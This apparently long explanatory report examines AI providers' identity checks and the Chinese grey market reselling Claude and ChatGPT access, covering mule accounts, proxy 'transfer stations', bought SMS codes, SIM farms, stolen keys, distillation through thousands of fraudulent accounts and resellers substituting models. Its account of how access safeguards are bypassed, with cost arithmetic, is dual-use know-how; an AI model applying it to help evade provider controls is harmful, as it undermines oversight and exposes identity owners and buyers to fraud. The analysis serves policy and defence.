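# Who bears the cost when AI providers tighten identity verification

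## What do AI providers check, and why?

Identity verification means checking that an account holder is a real, specific person. Banks have a legal duty to do this for their customers, known as "know your customer" (KYC), and people outside banking also use the abbreviation for similar checks. Since 2025, the companies that sell access to the most capable AI models have also begun verifying identity. Depending on the company and the product, someone who wants to use ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) or Gemini (Google) may have to enter a code from a text message, pay with a bank card, or show a camera their passport and then their face.

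Most people can pass these checks. Those who can't, or would rather not, can sometimes pay to use another person's phone number, card, passport or face, so every new check creates some demand for other people's credentials.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is a phone code. The provider texts a few digits to a number, and the user types them back. A correct code is good evidence that whoever is opening the account could read messages sent to that number at that moment, but it is evidence of very little else. The provider doesn't learn the user's name, and one person can control many numbers.

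A provider learns more from a payment card because a bank issued it. When a charge goes through, the provider finds out which country the card comes from and can assume that the bank did some KYC. But the cardholder may be the user's parent or employer, or a theft victim who hasn't noticed yet.

The most demanding check compares a document with a face. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists an original, physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card as acceptable, but not scans, screenshots or digital IDs on a phone. The user may also have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can open the records, for instance to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, Persona uses the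 selfie to match the face to the document and to run a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is seeing a live person rather than a photo, mask or generated video. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists nearly the same documents, plus a selfie if OpenAI requests one.

Passing this last check is fairly strong evidence that a particular living person was there with their own document, but it is no evidence of who uses the account the next day. A student could pass with her own passport and face, then sell the login. That would make it a mule account, which one person opens in their own name and another person uses. The term comes from banking, where mule accounts are usually used to move criminal money.

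Providers can repeat identity checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a Claude user who passed a check on 31 October 2026, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Repeat checks probably make mule accounts more expensive, since the seller has to stay reachable, but the second check, like the first, doesn't show who uses the account the following day.

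### How the rules tightened

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization for developers who build software on its models through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that developers needed a government ID from a supported country to unlock the most advanced models, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's stated reason, according to Singh (2025), was to reduce unsafe use. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI might also want to keep out developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client organisation. Developers complained at once. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer objected that the limit ignored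 people who run several companies, and worried about what would happen to the biometric data if the verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked.

OpenAI has since removed the 90-day wording. It now lets an individual verify one account or organisation, mentions no period after which the ID can be used again, and warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. Under the old rule, one willing person could verify about four organisations a year, but anyone who wants accounts in bulk now has to find a new person for each one.

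Anthropic's rules started with companies. On 4 September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in unsupported regions, such as China, to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, wherever the organisation operates. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models. Firms based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either.

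Document checks reached ordinary Claude users in April 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said that they applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, but the help page also mentions access to "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks, which could cover many more cases. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reported that the checks apply to individual consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers. OpenAI, by contrast, had begun with API developers. EconoTimes noted that by 12 November Anthropic had not released totals for checks or closures.

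US export controls have also given providers a reason to check customers' nationality. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received an export-control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody instead of sorting customers by nationality. A provider that already knew its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model, and advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality.

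According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, reports circulated in July 2026 that Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Ant Financial, were still getting around the regional rules by using Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. Anthropic reportedly responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

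Many Russian outlets then announced a new ban for 12 November 2026. It wasn't new. In Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which came out on 8 October, the company had described most of the changes as clarifications, and a journalist who compared the May and November country lists for Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found them identical. The rules exclude:

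- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered there, together with their employees, even employees who work in a supported country;
- companies elsewhere in which people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake.

From 20 November 2026, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's review and approval first, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval. Approved partners must maintain safeguards and investigate suspected violations.

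Google's recent steps concern the Google account as a whole more than the AI model. *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Google began inviting users to record a video selfie that would let them sign back in to their accounts. This ties the account to a face, though not necessarily to a name. At the end of November a developer's complaint about a suspended account went viral, and Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) and *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans* (Dent, 2026) reported that Google responded by expanding SMS verification so that more people can recover accounts themselves. Google added that misuse of Gemini disables only that service, after a warning. Some developers seem to meet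 an identity check in AI Studio, Google's tool for building on Gemini. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending*, a post on Google's developer forum, a hackathon entrant with a working card on file described losing access while verification was pending. However, the error message was about depleted credits, so the check may not have been the cause.

### What the checks are for

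Anthropic's help page lists three purposes for verifying identity: preventing abuse, enforcing its usage policies and meeting legal obligations. These cover at least six more specific aims, and a provider would need to know something different about the user for each.

Of the reasons to check identity, safety researchers care most about preventing dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Knowing users' names helps the provider deter and trace people who misuse its models. It also allows what might be called identity-gated safety measures, which work only if the provider knows who is behind an account or can permanently exclude that person. One example is special access for vetted professionals, such as security researchers. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends, and most people with bad plans have valid documents.

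Identity checks are better suited to the more modest aim of enforcing bans. Without some link to a person, a banned user can open another account right away. Requiring a separate identity document for each account brings a ban on the account closer to a ban on the person. OpenAI also wants bans to carry across companies. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language analysis *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), its new rule for intermediaries means that a user banned by one approved platform should not be able to continue on another. Mule accounts defeat the enforcement of bans more directly than they defeat the other aims, because the ban falls on the person who lent their face for the check.

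Identity checks are an odd fit for enforcing country limits. Anthropic's rules depend on where a person is, whom they work for and who owns that employer. A passport establishes none of these, only nationality, which is not among the published criteria. An employee of a barred firm who holds a French passport would appear eligible on the document alone. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users with Russian passports say they lost their accounts after verifying. One of them is a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

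Distillation is the training of a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

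That comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a keen individual user might also reach. Anthropic argued that the pattern shows up only across accounts. A harmless-looking request for data analysis becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. According to Anthropic, the laboratories got in through commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

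These are one company's figures about its commercial rivals. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its attributions but did not publish the evidence. It cited IP addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. Even if one attribution were wrong, the scale of the account networks would still be hard to dismiss. The larger gap is that Anthropic did not disclose whose names, numbers and cards those 24,000 accounts carried. A document-and-selfie check should stop many of the accounts if those people were invented, but if they were real, the operators would have to go back to them for documents and selfies.

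Anthropic responded by, among other things, strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said were the pathways fraudsters exploited most. The consumer document checks began two months later. They do not cover the API, which Anthropic said was one of the two channels the proxy networks used. Preventing distillation can therefore hardly be the only reason for these checks.

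Enforcing an age limit requires less information than the other aims of identity checks. Claude is for adults only, and when Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, it sends them to Yoti, a separate verification company. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the user can choose a face scan that estimates age without a document, an ID check, or Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the images and gives Anthropic only a yes or no, so Anthropic doesn't learn who the person is.

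Payment fraud means stolen cards and unpaid bills. Anthropic doesn't name it among its stated purposes for checking identity, although its spokesperson did mention "potentially fraudulent" activity. A selfie could help by linking a card to a face, but only if the provider compares the name on the card with the name on the ID. Even then, a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because many honest people pay with a relative's or an employer's card.

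### Who may pay

A check that works as intended costs the evader something, and that is the point of it. The trouble is that some of the cost can land elsewhere. Displaced harm is harm that a protective measure moves onto other people instead of preventing. Counting the evader and the provider, six groups may end up paying:

- Evaders pay in money and inconvenience, and some give up.
- People whose identities others use may have sold a face or a document for a small sum, lent it without understanding, or lost it to a thief. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported in late November that Chinese sellers had gone looking for living people to stand in as account holders for Claude's check.
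- Honest users spend time and hand over biometric data, and a few lose accounts they were entitled to keep.
- Customers of access resellers, the middlemen who sell use of an AI model through accounts in other people's names, can lose what they paid for when the provider closes the account.
- Third-party fraud victims may never have used an AI model. A passport image that someone collects for an AI account could also serve to open a loan. Some of that fraud would have happened anyway, and only the remainder is added harm, the part that would not have happened without the check.
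- The provider pays for the verification and loses some customers. In Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* the analysts expected frustrated users to leave for companies that ask for nothing, or to run models on their own machines, and expected Anthropic to have to defend both its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals.

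## Who resells AI access, and what happens to the buyers?

People who can't get their own AI account, or don't want to pay full price for one, can buy access from a reseller. Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies count to measure usage. Zilan Qian is a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab.

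Chinese developers call a reseller a "transfer station" (中转站). The reseller runs a server outside China and keeps a stock of AI accounts. The customer's software sends each request to the server, which passes it to Anthropic under one of those accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the account and an internet address in a permitted country, but not the customer. The customer pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app and doesn't need a foreign bank card or phone number.

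Nobody has a good count of these businesses. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (October 2026), one occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar services. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a ZDNet Korea column, cites The Information's estimate of between thousands and tens of thousands of resellers in China, a range so wide that it is little more than a guess. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes sellers openly advertising both ChatGPT and Claude on mainstream websites.

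The buyers are mostly ordinary people. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists, individual developers and companies that use a reseller for internal work. Wired's reporters met academics and engineers who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, 2026). Some people buy whole accounts instead, and many Claude users in China complain of suspensions without warning. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, replied that the company enforces its policies with a range of evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to disrupt the proxy networks.

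### Suppliers, resellers and customers

The supply chain that Qian describes starts with account merchants, who register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Other businesses rent out foreign phone numbers, provide payment cards or find people to pass a document-and-selfie check. The reseller buys from these suppliers, runs the server, collects the money and tries to retire each account before Anthropic flags it. Some of the reseller's customers buy wholesale and resell to individuals.

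Almost nobody runs the whole resale chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. 안 adds that some suppliers create accounts from email addresses and identity data that they kept from earlier cryptocurrency or online shopping businesses. If so, some AI accounts may be in the names of people who once bought something from an unrelated business and don't know the accounts exist.

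If Anthropic bans every account one reseller holds, the reseller buys more from the merchants who supplied them. According to 안, some operators specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours. If the reseller gives up, its customers move to a competitor who buys from the same merchants. Closing down a merchant has much the same result, since resellers can turn to another. A provider could stop the trade only by making accounts scarce everywhere at once or by removing the reason to want them.

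Chinese law probably helps keep the trade scattered among small resellers. AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that the authorities leave most small unregistered resellers alone, but that the business becomes more dangerous as it grows. Operators therefore have a reason to stay small, which means each ban removes less of the trade.

Qian's description of this chain is well informed but rough, because she relied on public discussions among Chinese developers, desk research and informal conversations rather than a survey. Her central claim, that new accounts quickly replace banned ones, is consistent with what Anthropic reported in February 2026. Her description of the smaller suppliers' roles relies more on what people in the trade told her.

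### Why access is so cheap

Qian found that resellers typically sold a dollar's worth of Claude usage for about one yuan, or 14 US cents, even though they have to pay for accounts, servers and replacements. She puts the usual discount from Anthropic's price at 70 to 90%.

In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers in June, writing for a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The ten cheapest sold at median discounts of 94 to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, roughly $60. Anthropic had introduced document checks two months earlier, but they had evidently not ended cheap access.

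Chinese developers explain the prices with a phrase from restaurant menus, "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃). The reseller earns from the same request three times: by selling access, by delivering less than the customer ordered, and by selling a record of the conversation. The first meal depends on getting usage for less than Anthropic charges for it. Qian describes these sources:

- **Free credits.** Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 to try the service, and merchants open many accounts to collect it.
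- **Spare allowance.** Some account holders sell the usage they don't need.
- **Discounts.** Resellers obtain corporate or educational prices and sell at a markup.
- **Split subscriptions.** Anthropic's Max plan costs up to $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy through the API. Resellers divide one plan among many customers, and 안 puts the number in the dozens.
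- **Stolen cards.** An account that somebody else's card pays for costs the reseller almost nothing.

To fill that $3,333 package from free credits alone, a merchant would need about 667 new accounts. The buyer's $60 is 9 cents per account, which would have to cover a phone number, labour and everyone's profit. Splitting subscriptions can go further, but to break even, the reseller must get $10 of usage from each subscription dollar at a 90% discount and $50 at a 98% discount. These legal-looking sources therefore probably don't explain the deepest discounts, which may instead depend on something like stolen payment details, a cheaper product or income from another buyer. Qian could not establish what share of the supply comes from stolen cards.

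Resellers can also advertise low prices because they do the metering. A reseller who counts 1,000 tokens as 3,000 can offer a low price per token and still make money. Some overcounting could be an unintended result of switching accounts. Providers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent and that they still have in temporary storage, but a reseller who keeps switching accounts loses that discount, and the customer pays full price for the same text again. Qian writes that outsiders can hardly distinguish this waste from deliberate padding. Advertised discounts therefore overstate what buyers save, though nobody has measured by how much.

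### Is it the model on the label?

A customer who pays a reseller for Claude Opus, an expensive model, cannot see which model answers. The reseller could send the request to a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one and label the reply as Opus. Users complain about this often enough to have a word for it, 降智, roughly "dumbed down".

The best evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The team examined papers from two 2024 research conferences and found 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API, 21 of them through a reseller. They then searched for the same resellers in other public code and repeated the process, finding 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers. Journals or peer-reviewed conferences had accepted 116 of those papers.

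The CISPA team tested three of the 17 resellers, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, although Qian and 안 both write that it audited all 17. It put the same questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, through the official API and through each reseller, and averaged three runs. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37.00% through the resellers.

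That gap is poor proof that resellers swap models, though it has become the standard one. The researchers also ran a fingerprinting test, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model. On the medical exam, they also agreed with the official model at oddly similar rates, from 49.57 to 49.65% of cases. Perhaps the three bought from the same supplier, or all cut the model off in the same way before it finished reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say that performance figures alone are not enough to determine the cause.

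The fingerprints of the other models are more damaging. The three resellers each offered all eight models, and 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed the test. In trials on models of known identity, the method wrongly flagged a genuine one 3% of the time, so error should account for about one of the 11 failures. In six cases the replies resembled those of a weaker model than the one on sale. Two resellers' GPT-5, for instance, looked like a small, freely downloadable Chinese model. In four others the replies matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. That substitution wouldn't save a reseller money, so careless routing or a test error seems more likely there than cheating.

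Some resellers appear to sell one model as another. Zhang and colleagues don't extend this finding to the 14 resellers they didn't test, and none of the eight models in their study was Claude. The evidence of swapping for Claude is still users' complaints.

Resellers can also affect people who never bought from them. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers when the team queried Google directly and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher who relied on a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it is, and readers of the researcher's paper could not have known.

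Buyers who feel cheated have few places to complain. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration in China. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Anyone who had paid one of those four in advance for tokens would have had trouble finding the seller or getting a refund.

### What happens to the logs

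A customer's messages and the replies all pass through the reseller's server. For a programmer, these can include a company's private code, the mistakes in it and the conversation in which Claude fixed them, which other AI developers would find useful for training. In May, Qian reported that several Chinese developers regarded resale as a way to attract customers and the logs of these exchanges as the real source of profit. She also wrote that systematic harvesting and sale of the logs remained unverified. The indirect evidence was that collections of Claude's reasoning were circulating online with no clear origin.

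According to 안, Anthropic alleged in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that SenseTime, a Chinese AI firm, had bought records of users' conversations with Claude from a data broker and trained a model on them. The users had gone through a resale service, which had stored their conversations. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a resale service through a separate legal entity that did not disclose the connection. That service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. 안 discloses that he is MiniMax's marketing partner in South Korea, which gives him a reason to play the story down, yet he reports it in full.

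Log sales had been only a rumour, and these allegations name a buyer. They are harder to check than Anthropic's February figures, because Anthropic can monitor its own traffic but a sale between two other firms would not appear there, and 안 doesn't explain how the company learned of it. One buyer doesn't show that most resellers sell logs, though a careful customer should probably assume that theirs might.

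Some people who never dealt with a reseller had their conversations sent to Claude. According to 안, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic suspected of links to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu, and the footage went to Claude's servers. The Information reported that China's internet regulator summoned all seven firms Anthropic had named, then narrowed its investigation to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Chinese officials had mostly tolerated domestic firms' use of American models until then, and 안 thinks the flow of police and surveillance data out of the country changed their minds.

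Qian also passes on warnings that resellers could use customers' logs for scams or blackmail. She gives no case of either.

### What Anthropic earned from rule-breaking accounts

Customers often pay substantial sums before their accounts are banned. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic booked this revenue before it limited or closed their accounts.

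The 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic attributed to customers it flagged does not measure the size of the resale trade, because it covers every kind of breach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) specifies violations of either usage policies or commercial terms, which could include a spammer or a paying Chinese-owned subsidiary. The filing does not identify the customers. The figure also leaves out accounts that Anthropic has not caught and resellers who use only free credits, since they bring in no revenue. Resale could therefore account for a small part of the 5% to 7%, or its true value could exceed that figure.

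Anthropic expects the share to shrink because it expanded its detection in August and September, though it warned that some banned users may return under new accounts. The figure shows that enforcement costs the provider something, and that Anthropic earned money for a while from customers its rules were supposed to exclude.

### Stolen accounts and keys

Instead of opening a new account, a thief can take over an existing one or steal an API key, the string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. The key's owner has already passed whatever checks the provider required, so the provider sees a customer in good standing.

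Evidence that stolen credentials supply this market is thin. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news article about Anthropic's September report, says the accused laboratories used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, among other means, but gives no numbers. Lenhard, who once worked on a service that connects developers to AI models, recalls friends telling him of companies that lost millions of dollars a day to abuse. But he counts the mass collection of free credits as abuse too, so even if the stories are accurate, they don't show how much was lost to theft.

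Who pays for a theft depends largely on how the provider bills the account:

| What the thief takes | What the reseller can use | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| An API key | As much as the owner's balance or spending limit allows | The owner, unless the provider cancels the charges |
| A subscription account | The rest of the monthly allowance | The owner, who may lose the allowance and, if the provider bans the account, the account too |
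| A payment card | New accounts, until the card stops working | The cardholder if they don't notice; otherwise usually the provider or a bank |

The first row is the most worrying for individuals and small firms. A subscriber can lose only what a flat monthly fee buys, but API charges grow with every request, and a reseller can send requests day and night. The owner may not find out until the bill arrives. The owner's loss depends heavily on how often providers cancel such bills, and neither Qian nor Lenhard gives any evidence on that.

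Identity checks could make this problem worse. If a provider demands a passport and a selfie for each new account, existing verified accounts and verified companies' keys become more valuable. A reseller who finds new accounts too expensive may buy stolen ones instead, which would harm people who had complied with the check. Repeat checks could limit the damage from a stolen subscription account, since the thief would have to match the owner's face, but they would do little about a stolen key, which the thief can use while the owner keeps passing every check.

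## Who supplies the phone numbers and cards?

A merchant who opens AI accounts in bulk needs phone numbers and often payment cards, but not the phones themselves, because the provider asks only for the code it texted. There is a large trade in such codes, sold one at a time. The customer picks a website and a country, pays, and gets a number and any code texted to it, but doesn't learn whose number it was.

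### What a code costs

Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the prices of these codes every day in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. They presented the index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025), when it covered 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and wrote a program that collects prices and stock from a few of the larger ones.

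A verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia over the year to July 2025, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID.

These are asking prices, and many codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Businesses can rent virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand, but these often carry data that identifies them as rented, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks much like any other customer's. If a seller charges for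 failures and only 21% of codes work, each working code costs almost five times the asking price, so a buyer who needs working accounts may pay well above the average asking price.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer codes, along with cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. It gives no price for OpenAI. Average prices for other platforms ran from about $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp, and an OpenAI code probably costs an amount in that range.

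Prices like these can't do much to discourage resellers. The $5 of free credit on a new Anthropic API account would cover the average code even in Japan, though only just. But the cost of a code matters at the bottom of the market. A merchant who filled the $3,333 package from free credits alone would have had 9 cents to spend on each account, and the average British code costs 10 cents. This is another reason to doubt that free credits explain the deepest discounts.

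A phone code is also weak evidence of where somebody lives. Prices do rise when buyers need numbers from a particular country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps tie an account to a visible phone number, so an influence campaign needs local ones. The researchers found no such effect for Facebook or Instagram, where a number from any country will do. An AI provider that accepts only numbers from supported countries would create some demand for numbers from those countries. But the United States and the United Kingdom are both supported, and sellers keep millions of cheap codes in stock for them.

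### What happened when Google pushed prices up

In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) followed the trade in phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. Their team bought 4,695 accounts from underground sellers and, with Google's help, examined a random sample of 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse.

The phone check was doing some good by making accounts more expensive to buy. The slides for *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, put the price of phone-verified accounts at $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without a verified phone. Then sellers discovered free internet phone services, where they could get a number by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. Google accepted several accounts on each number, and at one point a single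 solved puzzle could lead to 25 accounts. The price of the cheaper Google accounts fell by 30 to 40%.

In January 2014 Google blocked the numbers that sellers were getting this way. It also limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian mobile operators, to one account each. Prices climbed back to their earlier level, but the sellers stayed in business. When the team bought a new batch in April, the share that came through the most abused internet phone company had dropped from 80% to 12%, and some accounts used internet services the team had never seen.

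Google's restrictions on mobile operators also affected honest customers. By the team's own figures, 91 to 99% of verifications on the most abused Indian and Indonesian operators came from legitimate users. Two people who shared a phone on a restricted operator could no longer both use it to open an account.

### Why a price rise hits the honest user harder

Google's problem was partly arithmetic, and *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case. The paper studies defences against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. These defences usually require something costly for each identity, and they fail if one purchase can serve several identities.

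Let K be the price of a phone number, m the number of accounts it can support, and c the cost of everything else an account needs, such as an email address. Each account costs K + c if it has its own number, or K/m + c if every number is used for m accounts. The exact cost of g accounts that share numbers this way is K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c, where the brackets mean rounding up, because phone numbers are sold whole.

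Suppose a phone number costs $0.42 and supports five accounts, and other costs come to $0.05 per account. Each account then costs $0.47 with its own number, or $0.134 if five accounts share one. The table shows what each side pays after three possible changes.

| | One user, one account | Farm, cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.47 | $0.134 |
| Numbers cost $1 more | $1.47 | $0.334 |
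| Other costs rise by $1 per account | $1.47 | $1.134 |
| Provider allows one account per number | $0.47 | $0.47 |

If the price of a phone number rises by $1, an honest user with one account pays the full dollar, while the farm pays 20 cents more per account. The honest user's cost per account goes from 3.5 to 4.4 times the farm's. If the other costs rise instead, the ratio narrows because the farm can't share them across accounts, but the honest user still pays the full increase.

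Maleki and colleagues based their estimate on prices that the Google study recorded in 2013 and 2014, when a seller could buy a code for one account for $0.14 or a bulk SIM card for $0.14 to $0.42. They assumed that each card supported five accounts, because 58% of the abusive accounts in the Google data were on numbers shared by five or more. Other costs were $0.0057 per account. On these figures, assuming that every account needed its own number, at $0.14 for a code, would overestimate the farm's costs by a factor of 4.3 at the lower SIM price and 1.6 at the higher one.

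The market prices of the time fit this explanation. The cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents it would have cost to verify each one separately, so sellers must have been sharing numbers or using something cheaper. Today's factor is less certain. Replacing the old code price with the Cambridge averages for the US and the UK gives a range of 1.2 to 4.3, but the SIM prices in that calculation are more than ten years old.

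A price rise can be regressive, meaning it falls harder on honest people than on farms, when the two groups buy different products. At the higher SIM price, a person who needs one account buys a code and a farm buys cards. An extra cent on codes then costs that person a cent and the farm nothing, while an extra cent on SIM cards costs a farm with 60 accounts 12 cents and the honest user nothing. Anyone who wants to use prices as a defence therefore has to know which product the farms buy.

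The researchers also modelled a cap on how many accounts can share a number, though they don't recommend any one defence for every case. At the higher SIM price, a limit of three removes the farm's advantage. The cost of 60 accounts rises from $5.38 to $8.74, while a person with one account pays no more. At the lower SIM price, the limit has to be one. Some companies already had caps. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) found, using test accounts, that Google allowed two accounts per number and Amazon one.

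The model has some gaps when applied to AI providers. Most honest users already have a phone and don't buy a number to open an account, so K is zero for them regardless of market conditions. A smaller group pays the extra dollar, such as people whose only number is a virtual one that the provider rejects. A cap affects people who share a phone or SIM. In a survey for CUTS International's *Assessing the Potential Impact of SIM Binding Directives*, 86% of Indian respondents let family members use their phone or SIM for messaging.

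A more serious gap, which Maleki and colleagues leave for future work, is that farms spread the cost of a card across companies as well as accounts. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that "one SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms". He says sellers recover the price of the card on codes for Facebook and Telegram, so codes for less popular platforms are mostly profit. If a 42-cent card serves 100 platforms, it costs less than half a cent per platform, even if every platform allows only one account per number. An AI provider that started limiting each number to one account would stop farms from spreading the cost over several accounts on its own service, but they would keep the larger saving from using the card on other platforms.

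Repeated phone checks would make it harder for sellers to spread the cost of a number over many accounts. In the Google study, sellers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for a genuine user. India now wants messaging accounts to stay tied to a working SIM. A writer at Commsrisk, a trade blog, argues that this greatly raises criminals' costs because they must keep each card in use. The writer adds that a phone company can then shut down the accounts by deactivating the card. These claims are plausible, but they are opinion rather than measurement. CUTS International accepts the security aim but expects such rules to cause friction and exclude some users, because families share phones.

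With paid subscriptions, the price of a phone number barely matters. If c includes a $20 monthly fee, sharing numbers saves the farm less than 2%. Phone checks mostly protect free accounts and free credits.

### Whose names are on the SIM cards

A SIM farm is a bank of SIM cards that receives verification codes in bulk. In October 2025, police from Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland shut one down with help from the EU agency Europol. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes, the devices that hold the cards, along with 40,000 active cards, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. They also arrested seven people.

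CyberScoop reported that investigators traced more than 49 million accounts to the operation, or over 1,200 for every card the police found. The farm had presumably used many other cards by then, but the kind of sharing Dek describes must explain part of the ratio.

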